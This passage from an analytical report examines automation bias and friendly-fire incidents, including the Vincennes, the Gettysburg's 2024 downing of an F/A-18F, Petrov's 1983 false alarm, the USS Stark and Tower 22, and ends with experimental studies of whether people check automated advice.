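### The USS Sides

The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, had the same aircraft on his radar. According to Cox, Carlson judged it to be an airliner because it was climbing gradually, emitted no signals typical of an F-14, and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. He did not pass on this assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. This is close to over-acceptance, because Carlson's trust in another ship's equipment led him to accept a conclusion that his own evidence contradicted.

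In Fogarty's timeline, Carlson recalls that he rated the contact a "non-threat", partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. The second reason would matter only if he thought the aircraft might be an F-14, so he may have been less certain at the time than Cox's account implies. Two of his sailors did recognise the aircraft by its IFF code and altitude as a regular Iran Air flight. They said they had told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it.

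Rochlin (1990), who studied how organisations run risky technology, argues in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* that the crew of the Sides were free to try out different explanations of what they saw. The Vincennes's crew, he argues, had trained to operate an elaborate control system and reacted within the script they were already following. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the equipment. The airliner was passing in front of the Sides, not heading towards it, and the Sides was not in a gun battle. Rochlin grants that it was under less pressure. The sensors on both ships were right, so the Sides's simpler equipment is not needed to explain its crew's better judgement.

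### The crew or the equipment

Crist made the strongest criticism of an individual, writing that the adviser, an experienced and highly qualified officer, made no attempt to confirm increasingly frantic reports that a quick look would have disproved. The reorganised watch had also left an inexperienced officer running the air-defence consoles. In the last minute or so, that officer pressed "engage" four times while the console was prompting him to select a weapon. At 06:51 another officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, but no action followed.

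Critics of Rogers put more weight on what he did before the airliner took off. Cox writes that Rogers left his assigned station and chased boats into Iranian waters when they were not attacking any merchant ship. The shots near his helicopter were probably a warning. Other Navy officers believed that his aggressiveness had created his predicament. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the fight and for letting an airliner fly into it. He had also said publicly that the Vincennes was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. Fogarty found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined.

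The equipment made each of the crew's mistakes easier to make. The large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show altitude. The consoles showed it only as a number, so an operator had to remember earlier figures to know whether an aircraft was climbing. The air corridor appeared as a single line, which made an aircraft three miles from the centre look as if it had strayed. The IFF console did not follow the aircraft the operator had selected, and the computer changed the track number without an alert.

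Fogarty and Crowe said that Aegis had performed as designed, but they recommended changes to how it displayed altitude. Fogarty also wanted the IFF console to follow the selected track. Rochlin rejects the idea that the system worked. In his view, a warship's crew are part of the system, and the system exists to handle confusion and stress.

Rochlin is right about the system as a whole, and the design faults explain the F-14 report and the wrong look-up well. They are a weaker excuse for the report of descent, because the man who passed it on had the correct figure in front of him. Rogers had more of an excuse than his adviser, because he was fighting the boats, his ship was heeling in a hard turn at 30 knots, and he had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after first hearing of the aircraft.

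### The Army's machine and the Navy's people

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to contrast the Army's reliance on machines with the Navy's reliance on people. Fogarty's report does not support their statement that Aegis identified Flight 655 as civilian. Aegis recorded a steady climb and a Mode 3 code, both consistent with an airliner, but the aircraft's label in the system was "unknown assumed enemy" and later F-14. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that this was still left to human judgement. The Mode 3 code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3. The crew failed to use data from which they could have identified the aircraft correctly, but they did not overrule a correct identification by the computer.

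With that correction, the contrast describes the two services' mistakes fairly well. The Patriot crews believed a computer's label, whereas the Vincennes's officers believed their colleagues. The ship's settings that day also fit the pattern, since the crew had a close-in gun in automatic mode with a hold on firing.

The contrast is much weaker evidence about which policy is safer. It compares one Navy shootdown in 1988 with two Army shootdowns in 2003, and the Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote on unanswered IFF queries dates from 1991, by which time the Navy could have learned from Flight 655. The policies also overlapped more than the contrast suggests. The order to label everything from Iran an assumed enemy was as mechanical as any rule in Patriot's computer, although a sailor on the Vincennes applied it by hand. Crist said he would have that order corrected.

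## The USS Gettysburg shootdown, December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The jets were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed rebels in Yemen who had been attacking ships in the area for more than a year. Both aircrews survived.

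The Gettysburg has a newer version of Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes carried in 1988. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the Gettysburg as the first of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included major upgrades to its air defences.

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up about a mistake and persisting until someone acts. The Navy redacted much of the 152-page report, and most of the public detail comes from journalists who read the unredacted parts.

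### Two missiles in about a minute

The strike group had been in the Red Sea for about a week and had launched its first strike on Houthi targets only hours earlier, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence but had taken no part in planning the strike.

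Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the air wing's air-defence briefing had not reached every unit involved. When the Houthis responded, the group reassigned some of its strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him, and he had called his superiors about it at the time. The Gettysburg's crew, who were responsible for telling friend from enemy, therefore had a poor idea of which friendly aircraft would be in the air and when.

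As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the watch on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. A Super Hornet fitted out as a tanker was still in the air. Its crew saw a missile leave the cruiser and assumed the target was a drone they had been looking for themselves. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

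The second Super Hornet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Air Force Times places both launches between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT on 21 December (about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen).

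### From "unknown" to "missile"

Air Force Times reports that the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The Washington Times (2025) also reports that they appeared on the operators' screens as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have shown they were friendly. On this evidence, the computer failed to label the jets friendly, and people apparently labeled them hostile. Neither newspaper reports that Aegis classified a jet as a missile, as Patriot's computer did with the Tornado. Air Force Times does mention a track "falsely identified" as a cruise missile, but doesn't say who or what identified it. The investigators treat the launches as Hodges's decision, not as automatic fire.

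Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed version in early 2025 in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He relied on unnamed sources and wrote while the investigation was still under way. According to Eyer, the group was under an air-attack warning that night, which required its ships to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", a rule that made any aircraft labelled "unknown" a target.

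A gap in radar coverage probably made the jets look more threatening. The crew had reduced the coverage of the Gettysburg's main radar while the ship's helicopter landed, and they restored it only shortly before the engagements. The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft, was also having radar trouble. An aircraft that appeared suddenly, close to the carrier, would have looked more like an attack than one the crew had followed on the display all the way home. Eyer says the jet was misidentified as a "vampire", the code word for an incoming missile, when the ship detected it again after the helicopter had landed.

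### Identification equipment that kept failing

A friendly jet should have shown up as friendly in at least two ways, but the Gettysburg had trouble with both. One was the jet's reply to an IFF query in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4. The other was Link 16, a data link on which friendly aircraft regularly broadcast their position and identity.

Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, told investigators about intermittent IFF failures. Old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and replies failed to match up with tracks from the network that combines radar data from several ships. Air Force Times reports that the strike group had done almost nothing about a series of IFF breakdowns. An intermittent fault can be more dangerous than a complete breakdown because the display looks normal much of the time, so the crew has reason to rely on it.

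Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. It went down at about six that evening and came back just after nine, more than two hours before the shooting, so that outage alone does not explain the missing labels. The investigators also list a specific fault in the friendly-position messages, for which Eyer offers two explanations. He says that the ship's computer was holding up such messages, and also that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 at all. Either problem, one in the cruiser and the other in the aircraft, would have kept the jet's identity off the display.

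Later Navy statements support part of Eyer's account. He wrote that the Gettysburg's software had arrived with faults, unknown to the crew, that delayed Mode 5 replies, friendly-position messages and electronic-warfare reports. In December 2025 a Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up across the fleet. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis.

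According to Eyer, the ship's missile system automatically sends an IFF query before any launch and blocks the shot if the target gives a valid Mode 5 reply. If Mode 5 replies were getting lost, this last safeguard would have failed for the same reason as the original identification. The Patriot crew near Camp Doha had the same problem when they queried the Tornado's dead transponder a second time.

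A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the system often misses replies from friendly aircraft. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 tracks approaching the carrier are missiles, which never reply, and 90 are friendly aircraft. If the system misses 1% of the friendly aircraft, a silent track has about a 92% chance of being a missile. If it misses 30% of them, the chance falls to 27%. The Gettysburg's watch thought they were in the first situation, but they were closer to the second. They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, which made the mistake worse because it left missiles as almost the only explanation for anything still in the air.

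### What the watch knew

The Washington Times reports that the watch changed in the combat information center while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Others on the ship knew about it, since several watchstanders later described frequent failures. TWZ adds that the crew had not properly reported the faults up the chain of command.

The table lists the main evidence against the missile label. The last three rows rest on Eyer's unnamed sources, and press accounts of the Navy's report do not confirm them.

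| Evidence | Who had it | Why it did not stop the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Some jets had still to land | The carrier and its air wing | The Gettysburg's watch thought all of them were back |
| The IFF system was unreliable | Some of the Gettysburg's crew | The new watch did not know |
| The track was displayed in blue, the colour for friendly forces | The strike group's legal officer | The officer noticed it at 23:25, as the shooting began |
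| A radio call, "Stop shooting at us" | People on the voice circuit | The admiral's watch gave no order to cease fire |
| A valid Mode 5 reply from the jet | One operator on the Gettysburg | The ship then reduced its radar coverage and lost the jet |
| Radar emissions typical of the jet | Another operator on the Gettysburg | The operator reported them by pressing a button, and the message stuck in the computer |
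| A radio call that the jet was a friend | Someone on the carrier | The caller did not repeat it forcefully enough |

The strike group's staff could see a blue, or friendly, track for an object that the cruiser was treating as a missile, so the correct identity had reached at least one display.

The battle watch captain, the officer standing watch for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. Both launches took place within about a minute, so for most of those five minutes an order would have come too late to help the second jet. It could still have protected the third aircraft, at which the Gettysburg might have fired.

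Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports a finding that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. This is a demanding standard, because he had perhaps a minute to realise that the first target was friendly and that the cruiser was about to repeat the mistake. Navy strike groups use "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior overrides the action. The admiral was therefore much like an operator supervising a weapon in automatic mode, because the shot would go ahead unless he stopped it.

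Press accounts do not say how long Hodges had between first hearing of a missile and ordering the first launch. The investigators wrote that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This judgement concerns the group over the whole evening, not the captain's last few seconds. Much of the useful time came earlier, when someone could have counted the returning aircraft or warned the new watch about the IFF.

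### "The totality of information available"

A Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online quotes the investigators' conclusion that the decision to shoot was "wrong when measured across the totality of information available". TWZ's quotation shows that this meant information available to the commanding officer.

The investigators must have counted as "available" what Hodges's crew knew and what he could have learned by asking or by preparing better, since they also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team was "unable to help him regain it". Their statement that he had the ability to understand and mitigate both the defective identification equipment and the watchstanders' poor proficiency supports this reading. On this view, much of his mistake came before the jets appeared on the screen. A captain whose IFF kept failing should have treated a missing reply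 as weak evidence and made sure that his watch did too.

This test is broader than the one Jovchevski and colleagues use for automation bias, which excludes information an operator could not practically get. A message stuck in the ship's computer might count as part of the Navy's "totality" even though nobody at a console could have used it. The finding that the decision was wrong therefore does not show that Hodges, or anyone else, looked at a contradictory display and disregarded it. The broad test is fair to a captain, who is responsible for what his crew know, but it would be unfair to an operator who had just sat down.

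Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". That is harsher than the official findings on the Tornado and the Vincennes, neither of which found negligence. Eyer was only partly right in predicting that the Navy would put the whole blame on one commanding officer. The investigators blamed Hodges most, but also wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the strike group. Hodges left his post in January 2025, at the end of what The Washington Times calls a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has not said whom it punished.

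### Seven days out of 45

The cruiser Gettysburg and the carrier Truman had spent little time working together. The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Over the deployment, the two ships spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and the Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on 18 December, several days after the Truman. A strike group official complained to investigators that a joint exercise before the deployment had lasted only two days, so the crews worked through a list of tasks and never had time to try doing something differently.

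This matters because a crew that knows the air wing's habits can compensate for poor identification equipment. It knows roughly how many jets are due back, what route they will take and whom to ask about a stray one. On the night of the shootdown, the carrier and the cruiser were giving aircrews conflicting information. Eyer also claims, again citing unnamed sources, that the Gettysburg passed its certification for deployment at a standard the Navy would have failed in the 2000s, because the Navy had too few cruisers to hold one back.

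Fatigue may well have contributed, since the shootdown happened at half past two in the morning after a night of attacks, but the evidence for it is weaker and does not establish it as a cause. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators thought that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watchstanders to understand the situation. The explicit finding that tired sailors cut corners comes from a different investigation, into the arresting cable failure in which the Truman lost another Super Hornet in May 2025.

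### Trust, equipment and coordination

The investigators' criticism is the best support for over-acceptance. Breaking Defense reports that they faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They also wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

The term still fits only loosely, because it describes trust in a machine's threat label, and the displays labelled these jets "unknown". The crew put too much trust in the absence of a friendly label. Their mistake resembles an omission error, because they failed to recognise two friendly jets that the display did not mark as friendly. The charge of excessive trust is also stronger against those who had seen the IFF fail repeatedly than against the new watch, who knew of no reason to doubt it.

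The accident arguably began with broken equipment. If IFF and Link 16 had been working properly, both jets would probably have appeared as friendly, and nobody would have had to judge what they were. But the faults were frequent and some of the crew knew about them, so they do not explain why the crew still treated a missing IFF reply as meaningful.

Poor coordination explains that better. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence against its computer's label and no quick way to get any. The Truman's strike group had plenty of evidence, but the people who had it either did not pass it on or were not heard. A more sceptical operator on the Gettysburg could have prevented the shootdown by asking the carrier whether any jets were still out, but a better handover could have prevented it even if nobody was unusually sceptical.

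### American aircraft lost in 2026

The United States lost four more fighters in 2026 in incidents linked to friendly fire. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and accounts conflict about who fired. A ground battery might have relied on a computer's classification, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, while a fighter pilot might have used the jet's radar or identified the aircraft by sight. Until an investigation establishes how the shooter identified the F-15Es, their loss is not evidence of automated misclassification.

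Even less is certain about the F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, during the conflict with Iran. US Central Command has confirmed that the pilot ejected near the coast of Oman and was recovered in good condition, and that the cause is under investigation. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) cites people familiar with the initial review who believe that another American fighter shot it down. Iran's military command also blamed an American F-16, although an Iranian news agency had earlier said Iranian air defences had shot it down.

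Other reports raise possible causes besides friendly fire. World Israel News' *'WSJ': US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the Pentagon at first treated the loss as a probable hit by an Iranian surface-to-air missile. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* quotes a CNN reporter as saying neither hostile fire nor mechanical failure had been ruled out.

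The case for friendly fire rests mainly on American intelligence. Kahawatungu's *US investigating downed fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, which carries CNN's report, quotes an official who said that there were no flashes on the ground to suggest Iranian fire, and that intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking one another who had shot the jet down. This makes an Iranian missile less likely, but the source was anonymous and spoke within a day of the crash. Another official said that near-misses with friendly aircraft had been common in the strait, because fighters have to get close to drones and missiles to shoot them down and it is then "hard to tell what's what". None of these reports says that software had labelled the F-16 as a threat, but if an American pilot did fire, the investigators will have to establish whether any had and what the cockpit displays showed.

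## The Soviet missile alarm of 1983 and the cost of disbelieving a true warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged the alarm false, and he later became the best-known example of someone refusing to believe a machine's warning. Whether the Patriot crews of 2003 could have done the same depends on what he knew and the consequences of a mistake.

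### Sunlight on high clouds

Petrov worked at Serpukhov-15, a station about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow that controlled a group of satellites called Oko ("eye"). Podvig explains in *Russian Early-Warning System* that their sensors could detect a burning missile engine against black space but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, across the edge of the planet. This angle normally also reduced false alarms, because sunlight reflected from clouds had to pass through a great deal of air to reach the sensor.

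*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the failure. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up, in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main missile field. High clouds over the base, above much of the air that would have absorbed the sunlight, probably reflected it into the sensor like mirrors instead of scattering it. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches.

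They call this a guess, but it fits other evidence. According to Podvig's history of the system, the alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle sun reflections. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of them.

Petrov told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", after the target had passed 28 or 29 checks. If all the checks used the same satellite's data, a reflection that looked enough like a missile's exhaust could pass every one, so the number of checks meant little. Petrov said the strength of the alert had made him suspicious.

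### Petrov's reasons for doubt

The small size of the reported attack was Petrov's best reason to think the alarm was false. His training had taught him to expect a massive strike, and he later said that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. A deliberate first strike would hardly ever consist of five, whereas a malfunction could produce any number of false launches. This reasoning does not rule out an accidental launch, and it helped him only because the error happened to be small. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches.

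The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But these radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, so they gave about 15 minutes of warning, while the satellites gave perhaps 30. Petrov decided after about five minutes, according to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). At that point the radars would have shown nothing even if the missiles had been real.

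People the BBC calls satellite radar operators also told Petrov they had registered no missiles. They may have been watching the satellites' smaller telescopes, which Podvig describes as an auxiliary channel for operators. If so, their report was stronger evidence than the lack of radar detections, because the telescopes should have shown a burning engine at once. Protocol required Petrov to rely on the computer instead.

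Petrov also knew the system was new and unreliable. It had gone on combat duty only the year before, and only seven of the first 13 satellites had worked for more than 100 days. He was a technical specialist and, he said, the only officer on his team with a civilian education.

### What rests on his memory

The false alarm is reasonably well established. Petrov's part in it became public in the 1990s through a Soviet general's memoirs, so the story does not depend on him alone. But the details about the displayed reliability level, the other operators' reports and, above all, his reasoning come from interviews he gave years later.

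These accounts differ in small ways. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, which mentions more than 30 computer checks and less than ten minutes to decide, reports that Petrov was "drenched in sweat", but in the Sun Journal he says, "I was not sweating". Such discrepancies are normal in old memories and do not cast much doubt on the main events.

What Petrov did is less certain. The BBC writes that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but also that he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, and infer from his account that the General Staff was calling him for information. Most likely, he declined to confirm an attack and told headquarters that the system had failed.

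Petrov's reasons also varied. According to WGBH, he insisted he had acted more on gut feeling than on logic, and he told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50. The argument about five missiles may have been clearer in hindsight than it was that night. If he acted mainly on a hunch, his success does not show that another officer could have been trained to do the same.

### What his report could set in motion

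The BBC article calls a Soviet retaliatory strike "almost certain" if Petrov had reported an attack. Podvig disagrees in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). Launch alerts went automatically to the air defence forces, the General Staff and then the national leadership, so Petrov could neither block the warning nor order a launch. If the leaders had believed it, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only allowed a launch order to be transmitted. They would have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the order itself.

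Podvig's account is more convincing than the popular version because it describes the steps between an alarm and a launch. It is still a judgement about what frightened leaders would have done, and Forden and colleagues thought the launch arrangements of the time were unclear. Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, but his report could have affected how seriously his superiors took the alarm and whether they moved a step closer to retaliation.

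The same chain of command made a wrong dismissal less dangerous. If the missiles had been real, the radars would still have detected them with up to 15 minutes left. The leadership would have lost perhaps half its warning time, which is serious but much less harmful than losing all of it. This makes his decision easier to defend, even if he really thought the odds were 50-50.

### What the Patriot crews lacked

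The crews who shot down the Tornado and the Hornet had almost none of these advantages. They expected to see a single missile flying at a Patriot battery, so the size of the attack did not look wrong. The closest parallel to Petrov's five missiles is the 15 that Echo Battery's officers disbelieved the day after the Hornet was lost.

Petrov also had colleagues checking a source independent of the computer's output, which the Patriot crews could not do quickly. He knew about his system's faults, while the Army had taught its crews to trust theirs. He had several minutes to decide, compared with a minute or less for the crews, and he was giving advice that others could overrule. The Patriot crews expected that if they wrongly held fire, the missile would hit the people they were defending.

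Officers' responses to two American false alarms that Forden describes are a better model for a weapon crew, because the officers rejected the alarms by checking other sensors, which took no unusual courage or intuition. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into the early-warning computer, and displays at three command posts showed what looked like a massive Soviet attack. Within minutes, officers had looked at the raw satellite data, consulted the radars and cancelled the alert. In June 1980, a faulty chip made the displays jump from two missiles to none and then to 200, and officers again found no sign of an attack in the raw data.

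### Why famous refusals are a biased sample

A correct refusal to believe an alarm can become a story about good judgement, while people remember a wrong one as negligence, so anyone who collects only the correct refusals will conclude that doubting machines works very well. Suppose that 100 officers each face one alarm, that 90 of the alarms are false, and that every officer decides by tossing a coin. On average, 45 officers will correctly reject a false alarm and five will dismiss a real attack. Each of the 45 could later seem to have had Petrov's insight.

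Petrov gained his reputation only later. At the time, he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, and he believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment. A fair assessment of scepticism has to include under-reliance, which means giving a warning less weight than the evidence warrants. The attacks on the USS Stark and Tower 22 show the harm that under-reliance can cause.

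### The USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many redactions, shows that the crew had known about the aircraft for about an hour.

The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, visited the combat information center at about 20:15 and told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch the jet closely. The ship's own radar picked it up at 20:58, when Brindel had just left for his cabin. At 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief replied, "No, wait". Two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. The pilot fired the first missile at about 21:07. The ship sent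 its first radio warning a minute later, as the pilot fired the second.

The watch had good statistical grounds for assuming that the jet would fly past. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* notes that Iraq had flown 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. Iraq was practically an ally, and briefings had left crews wary of overreacting. At 21:03 the chance of an attack was probably still small, and shooting the jet down would have been hard to justify.

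The crew of the USS Stark could have done much short of shooting. Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had asked another approaching Mirage to identify itself when it was 39 miles away. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. That pilot never turned towards the ship. Aboard the Stark, two weapons positions were empty and the Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, was on standby.

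Distrust of an alarm may have played a part. The main operator of the equipment that detects hostile radar signals had switched off its audible missile warning because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him. The sound may not have helped, since neither operator saw a missile warning on the screen. According to the Naval Institute's article, the sensors may not have given timely warning either, since ships of the same class had at times lost track of simulated Exocets in a trial that week. Sharp was more confident in the equipment and found that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

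The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that Brindel and Moncrief received reprimands and would leave the Navy, after a review had recommended courts-martial. The Vincennes' officers went unpunished after killing 290 people the following year, and this contrast gave captains a reason to fear waiting more than firing.

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quoted anonymous officials who said that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning at the same time. The Hill's *Drone that killed US troops in Jordan likely evaded radars* soon reported an assessment that the drone had probably escaped detection instead.

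According to The Washington Post (2025), the Army's investigation upheld neither version. The radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south about four minutes before the explosion. The watch team and a powerful camera were following the American drone as it landed, and the investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Soldiers said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. The friendly drone was therefore a distraction. There is no published finding that anyone mistook the attacker for it, though the Army withheld more than half of the report.

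The crew's radars did not classify objects as drones, and the region's Army headquarters had refused requests for a better radar and for a system that could shoot drones down. But about 90 minutes earlier the crew had received a report that militias were discussing an attack, and they could have ordered everyone to take cover. The investigators found that the enlisted leader's team did not feel empowered to make important decisions, and that the night crew, on 12-hour shifts, was exhausted.

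### Fewer false engagements, more missed attacks

Commanders can reduce the number of friendly aircraft their crews shoot down by demanding stronger evidence before firing. This raises the firing threshold derived earlier, which is how probable it must be that a track is a missile before a crew should shoot. With the same sensors, the crew will also let more missiles through.

Suppose a battery detects 100 missiles and 900 friendly aircraft (these figures are invented), and its sensors can sort them only by how closely they resemble a missile.

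| Resemblance to a missile | Missiles | Friendly aircraft | Chance that a track is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Moderate | 25 | 20 | 56% |
| Slight | 10 | 70 | 13% |
| None | 5 | 800 | Under 1% |

With a threshold of 50%, the crew fires at the first two groups, shooting 30 friendly aircraft and missing 15 missiles. If commanders raise the threshold to 75% to protect friendly aircraft, the crew fires only at the first group, shooting 10 friendly aircraft and missing 40 missiles. A crew that fears missiles much more and uses a threshold of 10% misses only 5 missiles but shoots 100 friendly aircraft.

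Each of these thresholds follows from a view about which error is worse, so none is a mistake in itself. But a fall from 30 friendly losses to 10 does not show that the crew has become better at telling aircraft from missiles. The Air Force's demand for outside approval after the Hornet was lost could also have raised the risk of missing a real missile, which a count of friendly losses would not show.

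Better information can reduce both errors. Suppose a second sensor moves 20 of the missiles from the moderate group to the strong group, and five of the aircraft from strong to moderate. With the threshold still at 75%, the crew now shoots at five friendly aircraft instead of 10 and fails to fire at 20 missiles instead of 40.

The threshold also depends on the action. If a needless order to take cover is one five-hundredth as bad as leaving people asleep during an attack, the order is worth giving once the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.2%. An unknown object flying towards Tower 22 after an intelligence warning would easily have met that standard, and the same reasoning supports the Coontz's early radio call. But crews can't apply such a low threshold to every alarm indefinitely, because people who repeatedly take cover for alarms caused by birds will eventually stop responding, much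 as the Stark's operator switched off a warning that sounded too often.

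## Experiments on whether people check automated advice

Experimenters can measure how often people accept bad advice from a machine by deciding in advance when the machine will be wrong and giving a comparison group the same task without it. Accident reports can't show this, because they describe only occasions when people accepted the advice and someone died. Researchers have run these experiments with pilots and students since the early 1990s. More recent experiments use tasks that resemble military target identification, and one tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

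### Engine fires and unwatched gauges

The best-known early test took place in a flight simulator. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 1992 gave pilots an engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. The cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75% of the pilots followed it. Of the pilots who used a traditional paper checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. Some pilots would have made the mistake anyway, so automation accounts for about 50 percentage points of the 75% error rate.

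Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick followed this in 1999 with *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, in which students did a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users took it 65% of the time. There is no comparable figure for the unaided students, who received no advice.

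These error rates cover only the moments when the aid failed, so they don't show whether people do better overall without one. Suppose users catch every event the aid flags and miss 41% of the rest. If the aid fails to flag a share m of all events, its users miss 0.41 × m of all events, which is lower than the unaided 3% as long as m is below about 7%. An aid that failed to flag one event in 50 would cut the share of missed events from 3% to under 1%, even though its users were much worse at noticing the events it didn't flag.

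Mary Cummings, whose 2004 paper discussed the Patriot shootdowns, found a similar trade-off in a test of software for retargeting missiles in flight. A ranked recommendation from the computer sped up decisions but led to more errors when it was wrong.

Newer experiments with AI advice show the same effect in people who are not managing a cockpit. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells. On one type of sample, a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations. People who saw them misclassified 35% of those samples in the first phase, compared with 4% for people who worked alone. Telling participants that the AI could make mistakes lowered the rate only to 32% in that phase, but made a clearer difference in the second. The low error rate among people who worked alone shows that the task was easy and that the advice caused most of the errors.

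### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a military task and surveyed a much larger group, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia, China and Japan. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see all the features clearly.

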